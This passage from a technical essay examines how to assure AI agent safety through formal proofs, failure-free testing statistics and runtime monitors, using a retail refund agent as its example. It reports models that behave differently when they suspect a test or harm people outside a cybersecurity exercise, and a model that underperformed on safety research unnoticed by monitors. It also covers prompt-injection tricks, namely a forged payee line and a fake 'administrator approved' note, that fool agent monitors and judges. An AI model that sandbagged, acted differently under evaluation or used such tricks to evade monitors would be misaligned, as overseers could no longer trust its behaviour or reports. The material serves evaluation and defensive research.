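Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that the plan fails here because a proof is about symbols, and it applies to the physical world only as far as those symbols describe it accurately. To prove that a new molecule will not harm people, for example, researchers would need a far better model of human biology than any they have, and precise measurements of the conditions in which someone will use the molecule. Bloomfield and Rushby are also sceptical.

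Supporters reply that a world model can be useful without being exact. It can include possibilities that never happen, so long as it leaves out none that matter. The refund proof, for example, assumes that the language model might request anything. Developers can also limit the AI to tasks that can be modelled well, and watch during operation for signs that the world model is wrong.

This reply works for payments, but a more cautious world model makes it harder to prove that useful actions are safe. If the model allows that anyone who types an email address may be an impostor, nobody can prove that an agent will keep customers' addresses private while it reads them out to people who supply an email. The retailer can make the proof possible by demanding stronger identification or removing the address lookup. In biology or politics, a model cautious enough to be believable might allow almost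 any outcome, and then hardly any useful action would pass verification. It is hard to see a way around this without much better science.

Another problem is that "does not harm people" has no agreed mathematical form, although a specification can limit refunds or doses. Supporters can answer that a guarantee against a few specific disasters would still be valuable. That seems right, although such a guarantee would cover much less than the word "guaranteed" suggests.

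### When proofs become cheap

Until recently, cost was a strong objection to proving behaviour before deployment. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported a full proof of seL4, an operating-system core of about 8,700 lines of code. The proof took about 20 person-years, including developing the tools, and few retailers would pay for that much work.

AI has quickly reduced the human work that formal proof requires. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) reports that dozens of AI agents wrote it in 11 days under one researcher. The following month, Axiom Math announced in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) that its agents had produced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups in 24 days. The human proof runs to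 about 15,000 pages, and the agents found errors in it, most of them minor.

Nobody has to trust the agents that wrote these proofs, because a conventional program checks every step. A mistaken or dishonest agent could get a false step past the checker only if the checker had a bug. A retailer could use the same arrangement for a refund wrapper, with AI agents writing the proof and an insurer running the checker itself. Software proofs differ from mathematical ones in some ways, but proving a wrapper of a few hundred lines correct should be much easier than proving either theorem.

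Mathematicians, however, had agreed for centuries on the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem, that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. A reader can compare it with the formal version in a few minutes. The retailer has to write its own statement, covering what counts as a return, who owns a gift card and what the payment company does when a connection drops. AI can draft this too, but the checker only confirms that the proof matches the draft. The draft may be valid and still have the wrong meaning, as many translations did in the studies that Dantas and colleagues reviewed.

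Building the world model doesn't get easier in the same way either. The seL4 proof assumed that the hardware and compiler worked correctly, and more proofs about the same code would not have tested that assumption. Boeing needed a more realistic simulator session to learn how pilots would react to many alarms at once. Proving every line of the 737 MAX software against its requirements would not have shown this.

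Cheap proofs could still help find bad specifications, although somebody has to think of another property that the specification should imply. Suppose the retailer also states that every refund must go to an account the customer owned before placing the order, and uses an AI prover to try to derive this from the rule that accepts any payment method with "gift_card" in its name. The attempt would fail, and the prover could give a stranger's gift card as a counterexample. If each proof took 20 person-years, nobody would try this on a draft policy, but at a few dollars a retailer could do it every time somebody edits a rule.

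## How much failure-free operation can show

When no wrapper can enforce a rule, such as the ban on misleading customers, the evidence has to come from running the agent and counting its failures. Even a long run without failures only sets an upper limit on how often the agent fails, and doesn't show that it never fails.

### The limit after a clean run

Suppose each task has the same probability p of ending in failure, and the outcome of one task has no bearing on the others. The chance that n tasks in a row all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after such a run, statisticians usually look for the value of p at which the run would have had only a 5% chance of happening:

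(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If an agent completes n tasks without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. After 300 clean tasks the limit is 1%, because an agent that failed more often than that would have had less than a one-in-twenty chance of completing all 300 without a failure. For 99% confidence the limit is 4.6/n. If the agent fails once during the run, the 95% limit rises to about 4.7/n.

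Small test runs therefore show very little. Song's contract template requires an agent to obey its safety rules in every repeated trial, but ten perfect trials leave an upper limit of 26% on the failure rate (using the exact formula, which is better than 3/n for so few trials). The retailer needs about three million tasks without a harmful refund to support a claim of at most one per million.

For a system that runs continuously, failure-free operation is measured in hours instead of tasks. Showing that a system meets aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour would take three billion failure-free hours. That is about 340,000 years for one aircraft, or 340 years for a thousand aircraft, flying day and night.

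### Why aviation relies on other evidence

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, examines whether anything could shorten the wait for a failure. It considers a system allowed to fail once in a billion ten-hour flights. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

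One possible shortcut is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from six real programs. For one program, the trend implied that developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Another approach is to have three teams write the same program separately and use the majority output. If each version failed once in a million runs, independently of the others, two would fail together only about three times in a trillion. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

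Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion by a different route in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. They showed that if all we know about a program is that it has run for t hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is only 50%. Establishing a 50% chance of a billion failure-free hours this way would therefore require first observing the program run that long without failure.

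Confidence in the developer's methods could in principle make up for what failure-free operation cannot show, but a track record is also weak evidence. By their formula, after n successful projects the chance that the next one succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). A method that has worked ten times out of ten still has a one-in-twelve chance of falling short on the next project.

Aviation relied on process evidence before these papers appeared. The 1985 edition of DO-178 set no numerical failure rates for software because no method of estimating them was trustworthy enough. Littlewood and Strigini objected that regulators required a very low failure probability and then, because nobody could prove it, accepted "some other, insufficient method of certification".

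In 2011 they noted with some frustration that people were citing their argument in defence of the standard. These people reasoned that if nobody can demonstrate 10⁻⁹, regulators were right to certify software without that demonstration.

Defenders of DO-178 can also point to its safety record. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites a 2011 finding that no commercial aircraft crash had been attributed to a failure of software certified under the standard. The later 737 MAX accidents don't directly contradict this, since MCAS behaved as its requirements specified. The record suggests that the process works but doesn't show how much each part contributes, so it is hard to know which parts an AI standard could safely leave out.

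### Driverless cars

The same statistical problem applies to road deaths, but on a more manageable scale. American drivers have about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that it is no worse, a driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death (three divided by the human rate). A hundred cars driving around the clock would need more than 12 years, according to RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016). One death along the way would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles.

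Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety*, the RAND report behind the 275 million figure, found that some comparisons would take hundreds of billions of miles. It concluded that test-driving alone could not provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before the cars went on sale.

Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, compared 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025 with human driving in the same areas. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). By September 2025 the fleet had driven 127 million miles, and Waymo estimated that it had about 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers. Waymo's own staff did the analysis, but they used crash reports that the company must file with the federal government.

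These data are large enough to compare injuries but not deaths. Human drivers would average only 1.4 deaths over 127 million miles, too few to tell whether a lower count reflects safer driving or chance. Waymo collected most of this evidence while carrying passengers, so regulators had to allow the cars on the road before that evidence existed.

### Cheap tests and their assumptions

A retailer can collect evidence about a refund agent much faster. If a simulated conversation takes two minutes and costs ten cents, running a thousand at a time would produce three million conversations in about four days for $300,000. Butler and Finelli recognised this kind of exception and calculated that a system receiving one input a day, which testers could check in a tenth of a second, would need about 1.3 years of testing instead of more than a million. They set such systems aside because flight-control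 computers handle ten or more inputs per second, but a refund agent spends much of its time waiting for customers to type.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, point out that fast simulation shifts the uncertainty to the test equipment and to whatever decides whether each result is correct. If the retailer's checker misses half of all harmful refunds, the limit after a clean run is 6/n instead of 3/n. If it also wrongly flags one good refund in a thousand, somebody has to review 3,000 false alarms.

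The 3/n limit also assumes that the runs are independent, and an agent's runs often aren't. Suppose the retailer generates its three million conversations by rewording 1,000 basic situations. If the wording hardly affects whether the agent succeeds, the retailer has effectively run about 1,000 trials, so the limit is 0.3% instead of one in a million. Testers can reduce this problem by drawing situations from real customer records, but they can't remove it, because every copy of the agent uses the same model and has the same weaknesses.

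Even independent tests can go out of date as customers change. An agent might mishandle one in a hundred refunds on orders paid for in instalments. If one request in 10,000 is for such a refund, the agent makes one such mistake per million requests, and the retailer may well be satisfied. Then the retailer promotes instalment plans for Christmas, and these refunds rise to one request in a hundred. The agent hasn't changed, but it now makes one such mistake per 10,000 requests, a hundred times as many as before.

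Fraudsters break the assumption more thoroughly, because they choose their messages rather than drawing them at random. Suppose an agent gives away money in response to one message in a billion. It has a 99.7% chance of passing three million random tests, but once somebody finds that message and shares it, the agent will fail every time it is used. Random testing can estimate how often ordinary customers will run into trouble. For fraud, the retailer also needs people who try to break the agent. Even if they all fail, that sets no comparable limit on how often fraud will succeed, because nobody knows how many attempts a thief will make or how clever those attempts will be.

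### Agents that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently when it classifies a situation as a test. If it does, more test runs will only measure its behaviour under test more precisely.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, an October report for the UK AI Security Institute, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that this makes good results difficult to interpret. They were following up the incident in which Claude Mythos 5 affected real people during a cybersecurity test. They ran eight models through 100 simulated exercises and counted how often each tried to harm anyone outside the exercise. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, while three newer Anthropic models did so in 1% or fewer.

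This apparently large improvement could mean that the newer models are better behaved, or that they are better at spotting tests of their alignment (whether they act as their developers intend). In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 considered that it might be in such a test in only 2% of runs, and the newer models considered this much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues cannot separate the two explanations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about which matters more.

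An AI agent can also finish a test without failures because it lacked the opportunity to cause harm. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never completed a harmful attempt in these exercises, but it usually said it stopped because of practical obstacles, and only sometimes because the action was harmful or out of bounds. It might do worse where the obstacles are smaller.

Suspicion may also distort results in the opposite direction. GPT-6 Astra made a harmful attempt in 32% of runs, but in 89% it stated that its tool results were fabricated. Some of those attempts might not have happened if it had believed that real people were at risk. The institute still advises evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence, which seems sensible because models in real use sometimes also assume that their situation is simulated.

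Asking a model what it would do is a poor substitute for watching what it does. In a separate experiment, Mythos 5 often continued attacks that it said, when asked directly, would harm real people.

All of this evidence comes from cybersecurity exercises, and Järviniemi and colleagues make no claim about other kinds of tasks. A refund agent may have less reason to suspect a test. A cautious retailer could still give the agent copies of real customer messages without carrying out its actions, much as the Vietnamese bank ran its screening agent alongside the normal process. This works best for the customer's first message. If the agent then asks a question that the human clerk didn't ask, there is no real answer to give it, so a simulated customer has to take over.

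### Certifying a failure rate

In April 2026, Levy and Perl proposed a framework for turning statistical evidence into a certificate. It separates choosing an acceptable failure rate from measuring the failure rate.

A public authority sets the highest acceptable probability of failure and the range of inputs over which that limit must hold, such as camera images with up to a given amount of glare. Levy and Perl compare the threshold to a speed limit, which also reflects how much risk a society will tolerate. They want the authority to publish both decisions before testing starts, so that a developer cannot adjust the target to fit the results.

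The developer then tests the finished model. For a car's pedestrian detector, the procedure goes roughly as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of images that the model classifies correctly.
2. Make many slightly altered copies of each image, within the authority's range.
3. For each copy, record how much confidence the model gives to the most likely wrong answer.
4. Check whether these scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), if necessary after a mathematical transformation.
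5. Use the curve to estimate how often a wrong answer would win, then average the estimates over all the images.
6. Add a margin for sampling error, and certify the model if the total is no higher than the authority's threshold.

The sampling doesn't require access to the model's weights, which suits a retailer that rents its model. After a significant update, the developer repeats the sampling against the same threshold. The certificate covers the model's error rate within the chosen range of inputs, but not deliberate attacks, unfamiliar inputs or changes in how people use the system.

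The curve lets the developer estimate errors too rare to appear in the sample, but the accuracy of those estimates depends heavily on whether the scores follow the curve. Language models' scores often don't, at least when testers add random typing errors to the inputs. The estimates can still be close. In one check, the method estimated that a model handled 94.44% of altered inputs correctly, and an exhaustive count gave 94.61%. An error of 0.17 percentage points is acceptable when the failure rate is about 5%, but it is 1,700 times a failure rate of one in a million.

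Levy and Perl suggest switching to a range of inputs where the scores do follow the curve, such as those produced by replacing words with synonyms. For the refund agent, the resulting certificate would be valid, but only for customers who make no typing errors.

The margin for sampling error causes trouble as well. It comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which for n images and 99% confidence gives

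margin = √(ln 100 / 2n)

Levy and Perl use 10⁻⁹ as their example threshold but don't give the sample size it implies. With Hoeffding's inequality, getting the margin down to 10⁻⁹ would take about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images, or some 73,000 years at a million images per second. Counting failure-free trials would take only 4.6 billion for the same confidence. Hoeffding's inequality, which Levy and Perl acknowledge is conservative, needs so many images because it holds for any distribution of scores and doesn't use the fact that failures are rare. Their automatic-braking example explains the procedure but includes no measurements, so nobody yet knows what threshold a real system could meet.

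An agent would need a different calculation, because the method assumes a fixed list of answers with a confidence score for each, whereas a refund conversation has many steps. The division of responsibility is easier to adopt. A regulator or insurer could define a harmful refund, set the acceptable rate and specify the mix of test customers. The retailer could then count failures and apply the 3/n limit.

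The acceptable failure rate need not be extremely low. Littlewood and Strigini describe British nuclear guidance from the early 1990s that did not allow anyone to assume that safety-critical software failed less than once in 10,000 demands, however good it seemed. Plant designers had to use separate protection systems to provide the rest of the safety they needed. Supporting that figure takes 30,000 failure-free conversations, which a retailer could run in about an hour, but the retailer would then need something other than the language model to catch the remaining failures.

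## What a runtime monitor can decide

A monitor can catch many of the failures that testing misses, and its task is easier than a model checker's because it checks only the current conversation rather than everything the system might do. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, point out that a monitor therefore needs no model of the system, which is convenient when part of the system is a language model. But the monitor has to give a verdict on an unfinished trace, because the conversation is still going on.

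### One rule over five steps

For a single order, a monitor can use a small automaton to check the rule that the agent must authenticate a customer before reading that customer's order. An automaton is a machine that is always in one of a fixed set of states and changes state when certain events occur. This one starts in "waiting". It moves to "authenticated" if the agent successfully looks up the order's owner, or to "broken" if the agent reads the order first. No other event changes its state, and it never leaves "authenticated" or "broken".

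The rule is undecided when the automaton is in the state "waiting", satisfied in "authenticated" and violated in "broken". The monitor runs a separate copy of the automaton for each order. In this trace, Alice owns order 4821 and Bob owns order 5177.

| Step | What the agent does | Order 4821 | Order 5177 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the returns policy | undecided | undecided |
| 2 | Looks up a mistyped email address and finds nobody | undecided | undecided |
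| 3 | Looks up Alice's email address and finds her | satisfied | undecided |
| 4 | Reads order 4821 | satisfied | undecided |
| 5 | Reads order 5177 | satisfied | violated |

The monitor can give a final verdict on order 4821 at step 3, because nothing the agent does later can undo the lookup. Bauer and colleagues argue that monitors need the "undecided" verdict, since a monitor limited to "satisfied" and "violated" would have to return one of them at step 1 without enough evidence for either.

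The retailer's policy covers every order, and that wider rule stays undecided until the agent breaks it at step 5. The monitor could not have marked it as satisfied at step 4, because the agent was still running and might yet read Bob's order. *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* explains that a finite run can show that a program has broken a "never" rule but usually cannot show that it has kept one. An insurer should therefore read a clean log as evidence of no violations so far.

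Software can generate these automata from written rules. Bauer and colleagues did this for a well-known collection of real specifications. Almost all the monitors had fewer than 100 states and transitions combined, so an assessor could check many of them by hand.

### "Never" and "eventually"

Computer scientists call the authentication rule a safety property, meaning that something bad never happens. The term has nothing to do with injury, and "never apply the same voucher twice" is a safety property too. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, give a formal definition. Write P for the set of acceptable traces. P is a safety property if every unacceptable trace σ has some opening part σᵢ (its first i steps) that no continuation β can repair:

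σ ∉ P ⇒ there is an i such that σᵢβ ∉ P for every β

In the example, i is 5. The agent cannot make itself well-behaved by apologising or authenticating Bob after it has read his order.

A liveness property requires something good to happen eventually. An example is that every customer whose return the retailer accepts eventually gets a refund. Here the definition is that every finite trace α has some continuation that makes it acceptable:

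for every α there is a β such that αβ ∈ P

A finite trace can never refute a liveness property. Even if a customer has waited three years for her money, the agent could still pay her tomorrow, so the monitor's verdict remains "undecided".

An "undecided" verdict is not much use to a customer waiting for a refund. *The good, the bad, and the ugly, but how ugly is ugly?* (Bauer and colleagues) splits it into "possibly true" and "possibly false". The refund rule is possibly false while any accepted return has not been refunded, and possibly true otherwise. A retailer could run this check every evening to list the customers still waiting, but the check would not show which of them had waited too long.

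Adding a deadline turns a liveness property into a safety property, so a monitor can detect a violation. Suppose the agent must pay a refund within seven days of accepting a return. If it hasn't paid by the eighth day, nothing it does later can satisfy the rule, and the monitor can report the violation. Someone has to choose the deadline, and the monitor needs a reliable clock.

Many real requirements combine both kinds. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "refund every accepted return, but only after the item arrives" means that the agent must never issue a refund before the item arrives and must eventually refund every accepted return. A monitor can detect a violation of the first part, but it can detect a violation of the second only if somebody adds a deadline.

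Requirements about rates need a specification language that can do arithmetic. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, notes that basic temporal logic cannot, so it can express "an alarm sounds within k steps" but has no natural way to express a limit on the error rate over a moving window. Other monitoring languages can do arithmetic, and a retailer that wants to cap the share of disputed refunds each week needs one of those.

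### What a monitor can enforce

A monitor can report a late refund more easily than it can prevent one. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) proved that a monitor that works by watching a program's steps and stopping the program can enforce only safety properties. Such a monitor cannot predict what the program will do next. If it allows a bad partial trace because later steps might correct it, the program may halt before they do. The monitor therefore has to reject every unacceptable trace at some definite step, and only safety properties guarantee that such a step exists.

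A monitor that can only stop the agent cannot enforce some safety properties either, including the seven-day refund. If the agent has not paid by the sixth day, stopping it guarantees that it will miss the deadline, because time keeps passing. Schneider observes that a deadline counted in program steps is enforceable, since a stopped program takes no more steps. But enforcing such a deadline does not ensure that a customer gets her refund. An agent that must pay within 20 actions keeps the rule if the monitor halts it after 19, even though it has not paid her.

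Other requirements depend on more than one trace. Suppose the agent must not reveal whether an email address belongs to a customer. The reply "no account found" reveals this only because the agent would have answered differently if the account existed, and a monitor of one conversation has no record of that other answer. The usual solution is to enforce a stricter rule, such as one fixed reply for both cases. But stricter rules tend to block acceptable behaviour, and in the extreme case a monitor that stops everything satisfies every safety property it could have to enforce.

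Later researchers let monitors insert actions, or suppress an action and perform it later. These monitors, called edit automata, can enforce some rules that are not safety properties. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) gives the example of a rule that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation. An edit automaton holds the payment back until the agent confirms, then releases both, so nobody outside sees an unconfirmed payment.

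Ray shows that this fails for an agent whose tool calls take effect at once and cannot be undone. If the monitor allows the payment, the confirmation may never come, but if it blocks the payment, it may interfere with an agent that was about to confirm. The one-day hold on refunds discussed earlier gives the monitor time to wait for the confirmation, whereas an instant transfer does not. Holding a call back can also stall the agent, which may need the result, such as a transaction number, before it can continue.

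Basin et al. (2012) refined the theory by distinguishing actions that a monitor can prevent from events that it can only observe. A monitor can prevent a refund call, for example, but can only observe a customer's message or the passing of time. It can therefore enforce "no refunds more than 30 days after delivery" by blocking late refunds, but it cannot enforce "refund within seven days" by blocking anything.

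Ray proves that a monitor that has reliable facts and can only allow or block actions can enforce exactly the safety properties that its memory can track. These include authentication before access, a daily spending cap for each recipient, and a ban on sending anything after the user withdraws permission. Ray also shows that if a policy language allows two general-purpose counters that can go down as well as up, no software can always tell whether a set of rules will ever block anything. A standard that expects assessors to analyse rules by machine would do better to require a more limited language.

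### Events that never reach the monitor

Schneider's proof assumes that the monitor receives every relevant event. His example is a rule against sending messages after reading a file, which works only if the monitor recognises every way of sending a message, including ways "buried deep within the bowels" of the system. A retailer could violate this assumption by monitoring the refund tool but overlooking that the agent can also issue store credit.

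In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) measured how much a monitor's decisions depend on the record. They replayed existing recordings of agents through MonPoly, a general-purpose monitor for temporal rules. Many of the recordings came from AgentDojo, a set of tests in which somebody plants instructions in an email or web page to hijack an agent. Each of the five rules prohibited risky actions, such as money transfers, deletions and outgoing messages, without earlier approval.

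None of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs examined recorded an approval. Each run has a single user message at the start, so the user cannot approve anything later. The rules therefore flagged every risky action, much as a list of forbidden words would have. They flagged 70.1% of successful attacks but also 29.3% of ordinary runs. In the banking tests, they flagged 79.2% of ordinary runs, because people ask banking agents to move money.

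A more specific rule flagged a transfer only if the recipient had never appeared as a payer or payee in the account data. Compared with flagging every transfer, this reduced false alarms from 44% to 24% of ordinary banking runs, but detection also fell, from 79.2% to 70%. The false-alarm rates come from only 25 ordinary runs, though Kekatos and colleagues also found a reduction when they pooled 700 runs from many models.

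However, an attacker can also write to the record. Kekatos and colleagues added one line to what the agent had read, formatted like account data and naming the attacker as a known payee. The rule then allowed 94% of the transfers it had previously flagged. They changed the rule to trust a recipient only if the name appeared in the result of a lookup the agent had made. The trick no longer worked at all, and the rule caught as many attacks as before. The revised rule would still fail against an attacker who could alter the bank's own data.

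The missing approvals are a weakness of these tests and need not affect a real deployment. In 52.5% of the recorded runs from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-Bench, the customer gave explicit permission before the agent changed anything, but no tool call recorded that permission. Kekatos and colleagues found it by searching the customers' messages for suitable phrases, and a monitor can use a phrase only after another program has interpreted it.

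### Facts that depend on a classifier

The same problem arises with the rule "never send a message containing another customer's private data". An automaton for this rule is easy to write and prove correct, but it cannot determine whether a message contains private data. A classifier, often another language model, has to do that, and it will sometimes be wrong. The proof therefore shows only that no message *flagged by the classifier* gets through.

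Ray gives a formula for what remains. Suppose a fraction q of messages break the rule, and the classifier misses a fraction β of those. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one bad message gets through in H messages is

R = 1 − (1 − qβ)^H

If one message in a thousand contains somebody else's data and the classifier misses 5% of these violations, a ten-message conversation has a 0.05% chance of a leak. At that rate, a retailer whose agent sends 100,000 messages a day should expect about five leaks a day. If the classifier also wrongly flags 2% of harmless messages, the monitor will block about 2,000 of those daily.

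An attacker pushes q towards 1. Someone who gets the agent to attempt a leak 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one past the same classifier. To keep that chance below 1%, the classifier would have to miss no more than about one violation in 2,000. These figures assume that the attempts are independent, which is rarely true of a real attacker's attempts.

A standard could still accept such a rule if the developer published β with evidence for it, but good figures are hard to get. Ray tested 23 models as judges on 132 short instructions, 35 of which described attacks. Gemma-2-9B, one of the better judges, had to block 78% of the legitimate instructions when Ray set its threshold to miss at most 10% of attacks. With a target of 5%, every judge had to block everything, mainly because the sample was small. The calibration method cannot certify a miss rate below 1/(n + 1) from n examples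 of attacks, and Ray calibrated on half of the 35, which is too few to certify 5%.

Ray also tested 11 judges on text with a short added note claiming that an administrator had already approved the request. For eight of them, the miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points. A β measured on ordinary messages therefore doesn't apply to messages written to fool the classifier.

Blocking can also change what the agent does next, which the formula does not account for. When Ray ran an agent on the same 389 tasks with and without one of these judges, the judge stopped 34 attacks that succeeded without it, but five others succeeded only when it was switched on.

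Developers can sometimes replace the judgement with a check on events. *AgentLTL* (2026) describes a rule that every item named in an agent's answer must appear in the result of some tool call. For the refund agent, this would catch an invented order number without a classifier.

If a classifier is unavoidable, it should at least be separate from the agent. In the incident-response system described in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026), ordinary application code decides whether an approval is valid and what kind of content a report contains. The monitor takes those facts from the code and never receives the agent's own notes. An assessor can then test the classifier separately and record its error rate next to the rule.

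### Bad work in the right order

A monitor for tool calls also does not measure how well the agent did its job. *An Approach to Checking Correctness for Agentic Systems* (2025) tested a group of three agents that greet a user, report the weather and say goodbye. The rules covered only which tools the agents called and when they handed over to each other. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then a strong model, the agents passed in all ten runs. When a small model replaced it in two of the agents, they sometimes called tools in the wrong order, and the monitor caught this. But an agent that fetched the weather correctly and then told the user the wrong temperature would have passed every check.

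Harm in the content of a reply is hard to catch this way. Kekatos and colleagues also ran their approval rules on R-Judge, a collection of agent records that people had labelled safe or unsafe. The rules fired on 23.6% of the unsafe records and 16.3% of the safe ones, so they did little to separate the two. Most of the unsafe records involved harms such as bad advice or misinformation, where no tool call looked wrong.

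An agent may do poor work on purpose. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without saying so, and that the company's monitors mostly missed it. To detect this, somebody has to judge the finished work, for example by comparing it with the same agent's work on similar tasks.

### Monitoring the assumptions behind a proof

Checking assumptions about an agent's surroundings while the system runs is the best technical way available to deal with false ones. Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2021) worked out how to do this systematically in *Towards a Holistic Approach to Verification and Validation of Autonomous Cognitive Systems*.

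Developers describe in a simple formal language how they expect the agent's surroundings to behave. Software turns this description into a model of those surroundings, and a model checker tries to prove that the agent behaves properly in it. If the proof succeeds, software turns the same description into a monitor, which runs alongside the finished system and reports any event that the description rules out. The monitor therefore checks the assumptions that the proof relied on.

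Ferrando and colleagues tried this on a cruise-control program that uses hand-written decision rules and no language model. The program receives four facts: whether it is safe to accelerate, whether the car is at the speed limit, whether the driver is braking, and whether the driver is accelerating. They set out to prove, roughly, that the car never remains in unsafe conditions without braking.

With no assumptions, the model checker had to allow every combination of the four facts at every moment. It explored 7,378 states in about 12 minutes. Ferrando and colleagues then assumed that the driver accelerates only when it is safe, and that the car does not reach the speed limit until the driver has accelerated. With these assumptions, the checker explored 2,947 states in four and a half minutes.

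They then changed the program so that the driver could always override it. The property was now false in general, because a driver who kept accelerating in unsafe conditions would prevent the car from ever braking. The model checker still proved it under the assumption that drivers don't do this. In a simulator, a driver who accelerated in unsafe conditions could crash the car, and the monitor reported the broken assumption at the moment the driver accelerated. The monitor took about half a millisecond per event, regardless of the trace's length.

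The report means that the proof no longer applies. It does not necessarily mean that the program has done something wrong. Developers can correct the description and repeat the proof. If the system is already in use, a person or a fallback has to take over, and the warning has to come early enough for that. A driver who accelerates towards a stationary lorry may leave no time for this.

This method also partly solves the problem with liveness. A monitor cannot establish that the refund agent will eventually pay every customer, but a model checker may be able to prove that the payment code will do so if the payment company answers every request within an hour. That assumption has a deadline, so a monitor can check it. If the developer had assumed only that the company answers eventually, no monitor could show that the assumption was false.

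The retailer could treat its other assumptions in the same way. The proof about the refund wrapper assumed that the agent had no other route to the payment system. A program could compare the payment company's records with the wrapper's log every night, and any payment missing from the log would show that another route exists. A monitor cannot check the assumption that only Alice would type Alice's email address, but the retailer could send a code to her phone and rely instead on the weaker assumption that nobody else has the phone.

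## Enforcing rules on language-model agents

In theory, a monitor with reliable facts can enforce many useful rules by allowing or blocking actions. Since 2025, researchers have built several monitors for language-model agents and measured how well they work. Most sit between the model and its tools and check each proposed call before it runs. They differ in how they judge a call and in what they do when a call fails the check.

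### AgentSpec: checking each action

AgentSpec plugs into LangChain, a popular framework for building agents. In LangChain, the model outputs an action, the framework carries it out, and the model receives the result before outputting the next action. Wang and colleagues added checks before each action, after its result arrives, and when the agent signals that it has finished. At each point, AgentSpec runs the rules written for that event.

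Wang and colleagues report that AgentSpec stopped over 90% of unsafe code executions. They gave a coding agent 750 risky instructions in 25 categories, such as posting sensitive files online. In their results by category, the agent tried to run code for 422 instructions, and AgentSpec's rules flagged 333 of these runs, or 79%. They probably arrived at their figure by excluding two categories in which the agent's code didn't contain the requested flaw, which raises the share to 91%.

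Wang and colleagues reviewed the 333 runs and judged that 58 of those flagged could have gone ahead safely. They also wrote the rules from the test set's descriptions of the risks, so the result is little evidence of how well the rules would work against risks that nobody has described.

In a second test, an agent controlling a household robot carried out none of the hazardous tasks when AgentSpec was on. Without it, the agent completed 79% of the tasks that involved breaking or dropping things. Its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3% with AgentSpec. Checking the rules took about 3 milliseconds, compared with 25 seconds for an average coding task, so most of the work is in writing the rules and reviewing the actions they stop.

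### Agent-C: making the model choose again

Suppose a customer asks about order 4821, and the agent tries to read the order before identifying her. Agent-C, the system that Kamath and colleagues built, handles the call as follows:

1. It fetches the facts that the rules need, such as who owns the order.
2. It provisionally adds the call to the trace and translates the trace and the rules into logic.
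3. An automatic solver looks for any way of continuing the conversation that would satisfy every rule.
4. If the solver finds one, the call runs. Otherwise, Agent-C discards the call and has the model generate another.

If the developer runs the model on its own computers, Agent-C can go back to the point where the model chose the tool and make the rejected choice less likely. Commercial suppliers don't expose the probabilities this requires, so Agent-C has to prompt their models again from the start. After a set number of failures, Agent-C gives the model an error message. It also rejects the call if the solver runs out of time, so a forbidden call can't get through because the solver is slow, though the customer may have to wait.

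Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on 165 ordinary customer-service tasks and 34 adversarial ones, in which the customer wanted something the policy forbids. Conformance, the share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule, rose from 77.4% to 100% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% with GPT-5. These totals combine four groups of tasks with very different results:

| Tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone | GPT-5 alone | Either model with Agent-C |
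|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retail (115) | 93.0% | 91.9% | 100% |
| Ordinary airline (50) | 70.0% | 71.3% | 100% |
| Adversarial retail (17) | 23.5% | 70.6% | 100% |
| Adversarial airline (17) | 47.1% | 78.4% | 100% |

A retailer with mostly honest customers would therefore gain less than the totals suggest, and one that attracts fraudsters would gain more.

The 100% means that no trace broke the rules as Kamath and colleagues had written them. The design nearly guarantees this, because every call had to pass those rules before it reached a tool. A conforming trace could still harm someone, for example through a refund to a stranger's gift card or a misleading answer that involved no tool call. *NOMOS* (2026), which describes another system for turning written policies into checks on tool calls, warns that a monitor without judgement will enforce a defective rule exactly as written. The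 NOMOS system takes its facts only from tool results and the customer's messages, whereas Agent-C relies on the model to record that a customer has confirmed.

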